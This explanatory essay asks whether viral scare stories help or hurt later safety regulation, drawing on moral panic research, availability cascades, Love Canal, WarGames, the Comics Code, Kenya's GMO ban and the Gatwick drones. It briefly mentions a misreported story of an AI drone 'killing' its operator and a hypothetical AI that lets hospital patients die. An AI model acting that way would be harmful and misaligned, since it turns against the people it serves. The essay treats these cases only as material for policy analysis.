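# Do viral AI scare stories help or hurt later safety regulation?

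## What counts as a scare story, and what it would mean to help or hurt

A scare story is a widely shared account of a technology causing or nearly causing harm, whether it is true, overstated or false. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a conference in Britain about a simulated test in which a drone run by artificial intelligence (AI) "killed" its operator, and the story spread widely online. On 2 June the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, added a notice to its website in which Hamilton admitted he had misspoken and that the simulation was a "thought experiment", according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*.

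Lawmakers hear stories like this one. One who heard about the drone but missed the notice might support a rule on military AI for a bad reason, while one who saw both might trust the next warning about military AI a little less. Whether scare stories help or hurt later safety regulation depends on the kind of story and on what counts as help.

### Four kinds of story

An invented story is not based on anything real. The "Momo challenge" of 2018, for example, was an internet hoax about a figure who supposedly urged children to hurt themselves. A misreported story, like the one about the drone, starts from something real, such as a talk or a hypothetical example, but reports an event that never took place. Both kinds are false stories because the central event did not happen.

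An overstated story describes a real event as worse or stranger than it was. For example, mods and rockers, two British youth groups, did fight at seaside resorts in the mid-1960s, but the sociologist Stanley Cohen found that their fights were much like the brawls other young people had been having at resorts and after football matches for years.

Some stories are true and accurately told, but that does not guarantee that anyone acts on them. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, point out that the European Environment Agency devoted a whole volume in 2001 to hazards that nobody acted to prevent despite early warnings.

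The kind of story affects how much of the case for a rule remains once the facts come out. If the story was false, lawmakers who used it to justify a rule need another justification. If it was overstated, the argument moves to whether the smaller event would have been reason enough. If it was accurate, opponents have no correction to point to, so they have to argue about what the event means. The kind of story also affects who loses credibility. An anonymous hoaxer has none to lose, but a colonel, a laboratory or a campaign group that misspeaks or exaggerates will want people to believe it next time.

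Whether the event happened is a separate question from whether the hazard behind it is real, and a false story can describe a real hazard. Hamilton withdrew his account of the simulation but, as PolitiFact reported, still called what he had described "a plausible outcome".

Lawmakers often have to react before they know which kind of story they have heard. A single company or a branch of the military may hold the records of the event, and everyone else has to wait for its account. Finding out whether the hazard is real can take decades. Public concern about acid rain rose in the United States in the 1980s, and Congress authorised a ten-year research programme. According to Hansen and Tickner, the programme's 1996 assessment found no known harm to most forests but real damage to some sensitive ones, especially high-elevation spruce and fir in the east. Proving safety takes even longer. The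 International Agency for Research on Cancer requires strong evidence of no effect before it lists a chemical as probably not carcinogenic to humans, and it had listed only one when Hansen and Tickner wrote.

Digital technology makes the wait worse because the product changes while researchers study it. According to the University of Cambridge, the psychologist Amy Orben and a co-author argued in *Science* that research on online harms, including those from AI, has fallen into a "failing cycle" and is too slow for governments to hold companies to account. People under pressure to act do not always wait for evidence. During the long argument over television violence, a 1989 editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* urged professionals not to play down television's effect on children merely because statistically validated research was lacking. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben,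 2020) quotes the editorial to show that the existing evidence did little to calm critics.

### Technology panics, and who calls them that

Much of the research on scares uses the term "panic." Cohen gave "moral panic" its sociological meaning in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), his study of the reaction to the mods and rockers. In his account, a condition, an episode or a group of people comes to look like a threat to a society's values. The mass media stereotype it. Editors, bishops and politicians take positions on it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. Then the condition disappears, fades from view, or gets worse and more visible.

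Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, sets out the checklist that Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later drew up for recognising such an episode:

- concern about some conduct or event;
- hostility towards the people blamed for it;
- a broad consensus in the reaction;
- disproportion between the reaction and the threat;
- volatility, meaning that the alarm arrives suddenly and can vanish as fast.

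Garland thinks the checklist misses part of what Cohen meant. The reaction is moral and involves a good deal of soul-searching, and alarmed people treat the conduct as a symptom of wider decay.

The Danish media scholar Kirsten Drotner narrowed the idea to new media. In what she called a "media panic", the media both start and carry an emotional argument that divides people into those for and against the medium, and the worry centres on children. *Moral Panics, Social Fears, and the Media* presents her model as an adaptation of Cohen's. Orben writes more generally of "technology panics", and radio is one of her examples. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and compared their habit to that of a chronic alcoholic. Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted to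 find their children listening to a radio play.

A technology panic is a burst of public alarm about a new technology that critics judge out of proportion to the evidence. This definition is awkward because it depends on critics, and people in the middle of a panic rarely call it one. Garland describes the term as a label that outsiders apply to a reaction they think is disproportionate, and he notes that sociologists rarely apply it to a worry they share. Six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, several leading scholars of moral panic declined to use the term for the public response, though they granted that the response fitted the model in most respects. About six years after the attacks, when feelings had cooled, other writers had begun to use it.

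In arguments about technology policy, people who call something a scare story often oppose new rules. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, drew up a "Tech Panic Cycle" and applied it to AI in a piece excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Tech panic cycle* (2024). The cycle ends with alarmists moving on to the next invention, and "the tech apocalypse never arrives", so it doesn't allow for fears that come true. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) is more careful, suggesting only that some present concerns about AI may fade as earlier privacy scares over portable cameras and drones did. But fading alone doesn't show that a fear was unfounded, because people also stop worrying once a rule has dealt with the danger or they have got used to the damage.

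Some concerns that critics dismissed were right. Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, set out to write another showing that fears of child pornography on the internet were overblown. In 2001 he reported that he had been wrong. He found that the material had a substantial presence online and that much of it was worse than most people could imagine.

Hansen and Tickner tried to count such mistakes. They collected 88 alleged cases of needless regulation of health or environmental risks and checked each against scientific reviews. About a third involved real risks. The evidence on another third was still unsettled, and several of the rest had never led to regulation. Only four were cases of regulators acting on a danger that did not exist: the US response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight in the southern United States.

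Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to how an earlier version of the study sorted risks. He thought its criteria counted risks as "real" on weak grounds, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values, or ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. The study could therefore have missed false alarms, which is a good reason to distrust the figure of four. Cox's objection gives much less support to the original accusations, because disputed evidence for a hazard doesn't prove that it was a false alarm.

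Cohen himself grew uneasy with the word "panic". In *The Idea of Moral Panic*, David, Rohloff and colleagues describe his later suggestion that there can be "good" moral panics, where the alarm is legitimate, such as those over pollution or state crimes. His fellow sociologist Chas Critcher would regard the phrase as a contradiction in terms. Either way, "technology panic" is somebody's judgement of an episode, and any of the four kinds of story might have set that episode off.

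### Four tests of help

Standard moral panic research measures success by whether the authorities responded, typically with new or tougher laws. David and colleagues give two examples from Britain. Stories of gin and ruin in the eighteenth century count as a success because they led to eight acts of Parliament. Recent headlines about "Booze Britain" count as a failure because they led to no new laws, although they may have left a more general unease. For safety regulation, a single yes or no leaves out too much, so it is better to ask four separate questions.

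1. Did lawmakers or an industry adopt a rule? This is the easiest to check, because rules have texts and dates.
2. Did the rule last? A durable rule is a law, regulation or industry code still in force at least ten years after the scare that prompted it. For AI the threshold is inconvenient: no rule prompted by a story from 2023 can qualify before 2033.
3. Did the rule address a real hazard? Hansen and Tickner count a rule as a false positive only if later science shows, with a confidence of at least 67%, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Needless rules do harm of their own. The 1976 swine flu measures caused some deaths and drew resources away from other health risks.
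4. Did people still believe later warnings? A fall in people's response to warnings after earlier ones proved false is known as the cry-wolf effect. It leaves no trace in a statute book, and the people who pay for it may have had nothing to do with the original story.

A false story can lead to a lasting rule that addresses a real hazard. Suppose a prankster stages a video of a delivery robot knocking down a child, and the video spreads. Within weeks, a state legislature requires every delivery robot to carry a stop button that bystanders can reach. Reporters expose the hoax a month later, but the law is still in force twelve years after that. Delivery robots do occasionally hit people, and the button prevents some injuries.

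But in the year after the hoax, an engineer at one of the robot companies warns that a software update has weakened the brakes. The committee chair, who remembers looking foolish over the video, declines to hold a hearing. The false story has led to a useful law, but it has also caused a well-founded warning to be ignored. If the legislature had instead required the robots to play a warning tune too faint to hear over traffic, that law might have lasted just as long without protecting anyone.

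Earlier technology scares offer three outcomes to compare: durable rules, backlash, and discredited later warnings. Backlash is organised opposition that is provoked by a scare, or by the rules it produced, and that weakens regulation. A single scare can have more than one of these outcomes. The robot hoax led to a durable rule and a discredited warning, and a trade association could add backlash by citing the video in its campaign against the next robot bill. Any overall verdict will be lopsided, because an existing law is much easier to see than a hearing that never took place.

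### The problem of choosing cases

The scares people remember are not a random sample of those that happened. Suppose 10 out of 100 scares led to a rule, and historians remember nine of those 10 but only nine of the other 90. A study of the 18 remembered cases would find that half led to a rule, when the true rate was one in ten.

Some scares are indeed forgotten. Garland asks who, apart from the participants, now remembers the alarm over the Teddy Boys in 1950s Britain. Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases include the scare over a supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, which faded without any regulator acting.

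Existing collections of cases have their own slant. A handful of works on false alarms and over-regulation supplied most of the 88 cases. The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume has the opposite slant and contains only neglected warnings. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. A reader who knew only one of these collections would be confident, and probably wrong, about how often alarms are false.

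Even in a well-chosen case, it can be hard to tell whether a scare caused the rule that followed, since the rule may have been coming anyway. Garland compares two scares about children. The fear of satanic ritual abuse in Britain in the early 1990s seems to have rested entirely on unsubstantiated claims, yet people went to prison because of it. Without the scare, there would have been nothing to prosecute. Ordinary neglect and violence against children are real, and Garland thinks that once they had become visible, they would have led to condemnation and controls even without hysterical coverage. In that case, the outcry may only have put the problem on the agenda.

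He concedes that the two causes are often hard to separate. The date of a bill's first draft can help distinguish them. If the bill was already circulating before the story broke, the story may have changed little except the timing of the vote.

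## How a scare story reaches lawmakers

A draft bill can sit in an agency's files for years before a scare gives lawmakers a reason to look at it. In the US Congress, an early public sign of interest is a hearing, at which a committee questions witnesses. *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) describes how a hearing is arranged. A member has to convince the committee's chair, the committee has to announce the date at least a week ahead, and the arrangements generally take a few weeks. A story that people forget within a week is therefore unlikely to lead to a hearing.

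### How a claim gathers believers

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) tries to explain how a claim about a risk can spread until politicians feel they have to act on it. It starts from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. An availability cascade is a chain reaction in which a claim seems more believable the more often people repeat it.

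Alarm keeps spreading for two reasons. People who know little about a risk rely on what others seem to believe. They also care what others think of them, so they may voice alarm they don't feel or keep their doubts to themselves. A woman who lives near a waste dump, for example, might think the newspapers are overreacting. At first some neighbours agree with her, but as the weeks pass fewer of them say so, and she begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. Eventually she joins in or goes quiet, which makes it harder for the next doubter to keep disagreeing.

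Officials feel the same pressure. TWA flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, and rumours of terrorism spread. Kuran and Sunstein report signs that officials did not believe the rumours but took them seriously in public because a denial would have seemed callous. A White House commission proposed new security measures 45 days after its creation, and within another month President Clinton had signed most of them into law. By the time Kuran and Sunstein wrote, investigators had recovered about 95% of the wreckage and found no evidence of a bomb or a missile.

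Some people set off cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call them "availability entrepreneurs" and find them in government, business, the press, charities and ordinary households. Companies that want limits on lawsuits publicise unusually large damages awards, and environmental groups publicise toxic spills. Many of these people believe what they say, partly because those around them do too. They commonly give selected information to selected journalists, as an environmental group did in 1989 with Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples.

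A scare story often reaches Congress through an interest group that supplies information to sympathetic members. Those members hold hearings, the group testifies, and journalists report the testimony. Citizens then write to and phone their representatives. If a law follows, it gives the group new occasions to raise the alarm.

A claim that spreads this way can still be true. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of global warming: if it is a serious problem but people treat anyone who says so as a fanatic, those who believe it will stay quiet and nothing will happen until somebody speaks up. They think availability entrepreneurs sometimes "perform vital social services" by speaking up. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls the theory the most important idea he has come across in 20 years, but he introduces it with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians frighten the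 public with mostly imaginary hobgoblins. That remark covers only half of the theory, because the same pressures can also hide a real danger when the first reports are reassuring and whoever sounds the alarm looks foolish. The size of an outcry is therefore poor evidence of how serious a risk is.

### From alarm to a bill

The economist Anthony Downs had described the rise and fall of public concern in 1972, using ecology as his example. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, list his five stages:

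1. the pre-problem stage, when experts and advocates know about the problem but most people do not;
2. "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", usually after a crisis;
3. a growing awareness of what a solution would cost;
4. a gradual decline of interest;
5. the post-problem stage, which Downs described, in a passage that Matthew Cahn quotes, as "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

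Peters and Hogwood noticed that Downs had not made clear whether government acts before or after the public discovers the cost. The order matters because if Congress has already created an agency by then, the agency has staff, a budget and clients who will defend it. To see what happens after a peak, they coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished one of its own bodies. This activity came in bursts but did not fall back to its starting level. In five policy areas, including defence and welfare, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before. Reorganising an agency does not always change policy, so the figure is only a rough guide to what government was doing about each problem.

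The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that draw public and official attention to a problem. In his account, they are rare, they cause harm or suggest that worse could follow, and the public hears of them at about the same time as policymakers. An industry that wants to keep the problem quiet therefore has little time to act before the public finds out, and groups that have wanted change for years suddenly have an audience. Many disasters still drop off the national agenda quickly.

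John Kingdon, another political scientist, helps explain why. He argued that major change becomes possible during a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. Somebody also has to bring the three together, and Kingdon called the people who do this "policy entrepreneurs". They keep a proposal ready and wait for a problem to attach it to.

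The four accounts are only partly compatible. Birkland's requires an event, while Kuran and Sunstein's requires only talk. In fact, Kuran and Sunstein don't call it a cascade if an event makes millions of people see a danger independently of one another. Downs expected interest to fade as the costs became clear, but Kuran and Sunstein think a mistaken belief can last indefinitely, since the people who might have corrected it have stopped speaking up. Kingdon would say that neither the event nor the belief gets very far without a proposal. His entrepreneurs promote a solution, whereas Kuran and Sunstein's draw attention to a problem. A hoaxer can therefore raise alarm with a false story, but somebody else usually has to have written a bill before that alarm can lead to a law.

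### What media storms do to hearings

Walgrave and colleagues measured one link in this chain, between news coverage and congressional hearings. They used 31,034 front-page stories from the *New York Times* and 15,435 hearings, all from 1996 to 2006 and sorted by topic. For each month, they calculated the share of the front page and the share of hearings that went to each of 16 domestic topics, such as health or energy.

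They counted coverage of a topic as a "media storm" if it rose by at least 150% on the previous week, filled at least a fifth of the front page and lasted at least a week. Sixty-one domestic storms qualified, and the wider list they came from includes the Columbine school shooting and Hurricane Katrina. The statistical model compared each topic with itself over time. It controlled for earlier hearings on the topic, the time of year, public concern measured by Gallup polls, and how much a few big stories were crowding out the rest.

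When there had been no storm, each extra percentage point of front-page coverage over the previous three months went with 0.26 extra points in the share of hearings. Each month with a storm added about 0.13, making it roughly 0.39 after one such month and 0.53 after two. Congress held about 117 hearings a month in this period, so ten extra points of coverage went with about three more hearings a month when there had been no storm, and four or five more after one month with a storm.

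This is good evidence that coverage and hearings move together, but weaker evidence that media storms affect hearings differently from other coverage. When Walgrave and colleagues analysed storm and non-storm periods separately, the difference was only marginally significant. Oddly, their coefficients imply that a storm predicted more hearings than the same amount of steady coverage only if the topic averaged at least about 18% of the front page for three months. The whole model explained only about 5% of the month-to-month variation in hearings within topics, so most of that variation comes from other factors.

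Walgrave and colleagues treat press coverage as one source of information about real events, and don't claim that it caused the hearings by itself. Congress would take an interest in a hurricane even if no newspaper covered it. The researchers also found that hearings influenced news, though less than news influenced hearings.

The study did not measure whether laws followed. Its data covered hearings, which are among the easiest things for Congress to arrange, but not bills, votes or budgets. The coders recorded each story's topic but not whether it was true, so nobody can tell from these figures whether false stories work as well as accurate ones. A video that millions shared online would not have counted unless it reached the front page of one newspaper.

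Some evidence about votes comes from research on a different question. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, examined 666 votes in the US House of Representatives between 2005 and 2018. The more money members had received from groups that opposed their constituents' position, the more likely they were to vote against their constituents. The effect was larger when a natural disaster or other big event drew attention away from politics. Attention can evidently affect votes as well as the scheduling of hearings. But a scare that fills the news might also give donors more influence over every other bill that week.

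### Love Canal

The best-known American scare that ended in a major law began at Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local board of education for one dollar. A school and a playground were built on the site, and houses around them.

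Love Canal overflowed in 1976 after several wet years. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, and the US Environmental Protection Agency confirmed this in early 1978 but said the levels were not threatening. In June Lois Gibbs, a housewife living nearby, read alarming stories in the local newspaper and began knocking on doors. By August both the state's health commissioner and President Jimmy Carter had declared emergencies. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense.

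Much of the health evidence that followed was poor. According to Kuran and Sunstein, studies presented to Congress in early 1979 reported very high rates of miscarriage, nervous breakdown and urinary disease, and other scientists discredited them two years later. In January 1980 the Justice Department commissioned a study that reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Somebody leaked it before the EPA had it peer reviewed, and in May the *New York Times* ran it on the front page. That month a group of residents held two EPA officials hostage. Within days Carter ordered the relocation of about 700 more families.

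Congress passed the Superfund law in December 1980, providing $1.6 billion over five years to clean up hazardous sites. How much did the chromosome study contribute to the law's passage?

The leaked study probably didn't contribute very much to the law. The EPA had been drafting a law on abandoned waste before the story became national news in 1978. Carter's first emergency declaration came 21 months before the leak, and by 1979 national television had already shown documentaries about Love Canal. The study's clearest effect was on the second relocation, which came almost immediately after the leak. The law came seven months later. The study must have helped to keep Love Canal in the news until then, but so did the hostage-taking, the lawsuits and Gibbs, who once took a child's coffin to the state capitol to attract coverage.

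It is harder to say what would have happened without any scare. Kuran and Sunstein think publicity about Love Canal was crucial to the law's passage, and polls at the time found that 80% of Americans favoured prompt federal action on dangerous abandoned sites. In Kingdon's terms, the EPA had a proposal, and two years of alarm got the sites recognized as a problem and created much of the political mood. Without it, the proposal might have waited years or passed with less money.

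Kuran and Sunstein doubt that the law addressed a real hazard. They cite later reviews that found no abnormal health trends among residents, and a 1982 EPA study, based on 6,000 samples, that found "no evidence of environmental contamination". That finding is hard to reconcile with the carcinogens in the basements, which their own account mentions. They also say that they chose their cases to illustrate rules prompted by cascades rather than by sound evidence, so their account is one-sided. The law covered abandoned waste across the country, so the health of one neighbourhood could not settle whether it was needed. Their more persuasive complaint is that the government might have saved more lives by spending the same money on improving diets or reducing smoking.

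The corrections made little difference. A panel that Carey appointed in early 1980 endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but Congress still passed the law. It then authorised another $6.9 billion in 1986 and $5.1 billion in 1990, which makes Superfund a durable rule by the ten-year test. Public interest also lasted longer than Downs's cycle would predict. In 1987, seven years after the law passed, the EPA found that Americans ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems.

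### What a warning shot needs

People who work on AI governance often hope for, or dread, a warning shot: an AI incident short of catastrophe that people take as evidence of a larger danger ahead. Some of them have looked at past disasters to see when such an event leads to an international agreement. They find five conditions that help:

- an established institution that can bring governments together and draft a treaty quickly;
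- clear evidence of what caused the harm;
- harm that crosses borders;
- political incentives that favour cooperation;
- a technical or legal solution that is already available.

The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant met all five. Fallout crossed Europe, Swedish workers detected it, and the Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 did negligible harm outside the plant and led to no treaty.

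The five conditions are a guide to treaties, and a national law can pass without meeting some of them. Three Mile Island led to major changes in American nuclear regulation, and Love Canal led to Superfund although its harm stayed in one place and scientists disputed its effects.

A second group of writers, who want to halt work towards AI more intelligent than any human, published stricter criteria in 2026. The event has to be likely enough to happen, and early enough to leave time for a response. It should also be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and conclude that AI development should slow down, and advocates need a response ready. A pandemic started with an AI system's help might fail on two counts, since investigators could struggle to trace its origin and governments would want more AI to fight it. These writers think it quite plausible that no warning shot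 will ever produce an adequate response.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, doubts that events persuade anyone by themselves. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), she imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and decides to let several thousand patients die. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. She argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next.

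Her main example of success is herself. She had thought for years about whether machines could master language, so she changed careers within months of seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation. One person's experience is thin evidence for a general rule, and this person's job is to prepare the public. Love Canal also suggests that the preparation can come later. Gibbs worked out what the waste meant to her neighbours after the newspaper stories appeared, and had two years to persuade everyone else.

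Still, Elmore is right that people have to interpret an event before it can move them. A reader commenting on her essay quotes the writer Gwern, who says a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same event can look like a near miss to one person and like a minor bug that engineers can patch to another.

A false story can meet many of these conditions. It can be as vivid, sudden and unexpected as its teller likes, and much clearer than a real accident. Nobody knows what happened in Elmore's hospitals, but everyone who heard that a drone had "killed" its operator knew at once which machine to blame. The 2026 criteria require only that people believe AI was responsible, even if it was not. Preparation may also help a false story, because people who already expect AI to turn on its operators will easily recognise it. The institutions, draft bills and political mood do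 not depend on the story, so they are equally available whether it is true or false.

Other countries cannot detect harm from an accident that never happened, and investigators will sooner or later find that it didn't happen. A false story is therefore unlikely to lead to a treaty, because treaties take time. Even the Chernobyl conventions took months, and governments needed more than three years to negotiate the pandemic agreement that followed COVID-19. A single legislature that has already drafted a bill can move much faster, and may vote before anyone checks the story.

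## When a false or fictional scare leaves lasting rules

Several scares that were fictional, poorly supported by evidence or never confirmed have contributed to rules, some of which lasted for decades, though the scare was not always the main reason for the rule. If the story that prompted a law turns out to be false, the law stays in force until someone gathers the votes to repeal it, and by then other people may rely on it.

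### WarGames and the computer crime laws

*WarGames*, which opened in American cinemas on 3 June 1983, is about a teenager who breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), Reagan put down his notes at a meeting on arms talks the following Wednesday and described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think".

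Nobody had presented the film as fact, so there was nothing to correct. It was also better researched than many news stories. The screenwriters asked Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation computer scientist who had helped design software for the real system, whether a military computer could be reached by telephone. Ware told them that some officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends. He had been warning about networked computers since 1967, with little effect.

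Fifteen months after his question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of telecommunications and computers and the first national policy of its kind. Kaplan traces it back to the film through a series of memos and studies. The directive's main author, a Pentagon official named Donald Latham, was already alarmed. He knew that the National Security Agency (NSA) had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and he assumed that other countries could learn to do the same. The film led the president to seek an answer.

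The directive, the rule that owed most to *WarGames*, lasted about three years in its original form. It put the NSA in charge of securing computers in government, business and private homes, although the agency was not allowed to spy on Americans. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected and pushed for a law to override it. In 1987 Congress passed the Computer Security Act, which gave a civilian agency the job of protecting the government's unclassified systems.

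The federal law against hacking has lasted much longer, but the dates cast doubt on the common claim that the film led to it too. A House subcommittee held a hearing on a computer crime bill in September 1982, more than eight months before the film opened, according to the transcript in the House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984). House members introduced six more bills in 1983, according to *Attacks on computers*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory summary. None of the six passed, but *Nervous System*, a history of the episode by the consulting firm BRG, traces their ideas into the Comprehensive Crime Control Act of October 1984. The Justice Department had also drafted a bill, and in April 1984 John G. Roberts, then a young White House lawyer, reported in *Computer Crime Legislation* (1984) that the department wanted it cleared quickly because Congressman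 William Hughes was about to move his own. Congress expanded the 1984 provisions two years later in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

By the time Congress voted, it also had a real case to consider. Teenagers from Milwaukee who called themselves the 414s had broken into computers at Los Alamos and, allegedly, a New York cancer hospital. One of them, 17-year-old Neal Patrick, was the first witness when a House science subcommittee opened hearings in September 1983. He said he and his friends often got in because nobody had changed the password printed in the manufacturer's manual. They had named their secret account at Los Alamos "Joshua", after the password in *WarGames*.

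The subcommittee showed a clip from the film at its hearings. Its report, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), used the clip to illustrate how easily an outsider could get into a computer and how a stolen password works, but did not treat the plot as evidence that a teenager could start a war. The subcommittee complained that the media concentrated on hackers when the greatest threat came from authorized users. Ware, who testified at the hearings, had made the same point about private companies. The subcommittee's first recommendation was a national commission to study the whole problem.

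The House Judiciary Committee, which handled the crime bill, described the film's automatic dialling as realistic in its report that summer. The description was fair, because the screenwriters had learned the technique from a hacker. But Congress had little idea how much computer crime there was. *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984*, an encyclopedia entry on the law, quotes a House report that found "every indication" of a substantial problem, although nobody could measure it.

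The film and the 414s probably led the law to pass sooner. Some version seems likely to have passed without them, since there was a hearing in 1982 and the Justice Department had a draft.

### The Comics Code

In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which used his own case studies to argue that comic books were turning children into delinquents. A Senate subcommittee held televised hearings on the subject the same year. Congress passed no law, but frightened publishers formed a trade association, which set up an office to check comics against a strict code before they were printed.

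The Comics Code covered drug use, the punishment of criminals and respect for authority, among many other things. It nearly destroyed horror, crime and adventure comics, according to *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013), an article from CBLDF, a group that defends comics against censorship. Superhero comics survived with changes. Batman, for example, gained a female admirer, Batwoman, so that readers would stop wondering whether he and Robin were a couple.

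The Code had no legal force. It worked because wholesalers were reluctant to carry a comic without the office's seal, so a publisher who ignored the Code might not be able to sell its comics.

Wertham died in 1981, and the Library of Congress opened his papers to researchers in 2010, according to an article excerpted by History News Network. Carol Tilley, who taught library science at the University of Illinois, went through them and found that he had changed children's ages, distorted what they told him and left out other likely causes of their behaviour, as the University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* reports. In her 2012 article, quoted in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wertham, Fredric*, she wrote that he "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence". The patients were real, so this was an overstated story with invented details rather than a pure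 hoax.

The Comics Code was already defunct when Tilley published her discovery, so the discovery can't have ended it. Marvel had left in 2001, and DC Comics and Archie Comics, the last major publishers to use the seal, dropped it in January 2011. People in the industry had questioned Wertham's findings for decades without bringing the Code to an end. The shift from newsstands to specialist shops did much more. Those shops didn't care about the seal, and as they gradually replaced newsstands, publishers were left with no commercial reason to ask for it.

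Publishers maintained the Comics Code for about 56 years without any government enforcing it. It let them tell anyone who proposed a law that the industry was already policing itself. Some publishers also had little to change to comply with it. Archie's comics about wholesome teenagers needed few changes, and its co-founder John Goldwater ran the trade association for about 25 years.

It is hard to say how much the Senate inquiry and the Comics Code depended on Wertham's false evidence. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists his book as only one of their causes. Publishers had also tried a weaker code in 1948, so they had something to copy when the pressure returned. But a psychiatrist with case studies was a much more impressive witness than an angry parent, and Wertham would have been less impressive if the senators had been able to check his claims against his notes.

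### Kenya's ban on genetically modified food

In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and his colleagues published a study of rats that had eaten genetically modified maize or drunk water containing a weedkiller. Photographs of the rats' large tumours spread worldwide. Kenya's cabinet banned imports of genetically modified food that November. The country already had a National Biosafety Authority to assess such foods individually, so the ban did not fill an obvious gap in the law.

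The journal retracted the study in November 2013. Its editor found no fraud but concluded that the groups of rats were too small, and the strain too prone to tumours, to support the findings. The rats did have tumours, but the experiment could not show that the maize had caused them. Séralini lost a lawsuit against three French journalists who had called his work fraudulent, according to *Let collapse of Séralini, LSK cases revive GMO march*, an opinion piece in the Kenyan newspaper Nation.

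The ban continued for almost nine years after the retraction. A government task force finished reviewing the subject in 2014, but the government kept the report secret. In 2015 the High Court dismissed as premature a demand that the public take part in deciding whether to lift the ban. Nobody in government had to defend the study during these years, because the ban stayed in force unless someone acted to lift it.

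A new president, William Ruto, lifted the ban in October 2022. Africa Legal's *Court clears hurdles for GMO foods in Kenya* reports that his administration wanted imports to protect people from food shortages. The Law Society of Kenya brought the first court challenge, which the Environment and Land Court dismissed in October 2023 for lack of scientific evidence, according to Down To Earth's *Kenya’s High Court dismisses anti-GMO cases, clearing way for cultivation, import*. In November 2024 the High Court dismissed another group of petitions because the environment court had already settled the issue.

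The regulator began consulting the public about a genetically modified maize the next month. On 7 March 2025 the Court of Appeal ordered it to stop. The judges suspended the 2022 decision, including any imports, until they could hear the full appeal. The law firm DLA Piper Africa notes that they did not decide who was right about the ban. According to the Kenya News Agency, they said the precautionary principle favoured such an order, "given what is at stake".

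Small farmers were by then among the ban's main defenders. The Kenya Peasants League, a biodiversity group and 18 other parties brought the appeal, according to NationofChange's *Kenya Court of Appeal blocks government's import of GMOs* (2025). The petitioners raised health and environmental risks, but David Otieno of the Peasants League also argued that the crops would deepen Kenya's dependency, and called the ruling a victory for small-scale farmers. The dependency argument did not rely on the rat study, so retracting the study could not refute it.

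Kenya's ban is a borderline example of a lasting rule. The cabinet lifted it about a month before its tenth anniversary, but because of the lawsuits, importers were still waiting more than twelve years after the study appeared. Of the cases here, the scare seems to have mattered most in Kenya. The cabinet imposed the ban within two months of the study, while the computer crime law and the Comics Code both built on earlier versions.

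### Gatwick's drones

On the evening of 19 December 2018, staff at London's Gatwick airport reported drones near the runway. More reports followed, and the airport closed for 36 hours, disrupting travel for more than 120,000 people, according to Insurance Journal's *UK to Extend No-Fly Zone for Drones Flying Near Airports* (2019). Transport Secretary Chris Grayling called the incident "deliberate, irresponsible and calculated" in the House of Commons on 7 January, according to the UK Parliament's *Chris Grayling updates MPs on the drone consultation response* (2019).

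Nobody recovered a drone or produced a photograph that confirmed one. Two days after the airport reopened, a senior detective said there might have been no drone. The police later blamed that statement on poor communication and insisted that the sightings were credible, but they closed their investigation in 2019 without charging anyone. The story may therefore be true, partly true or false.

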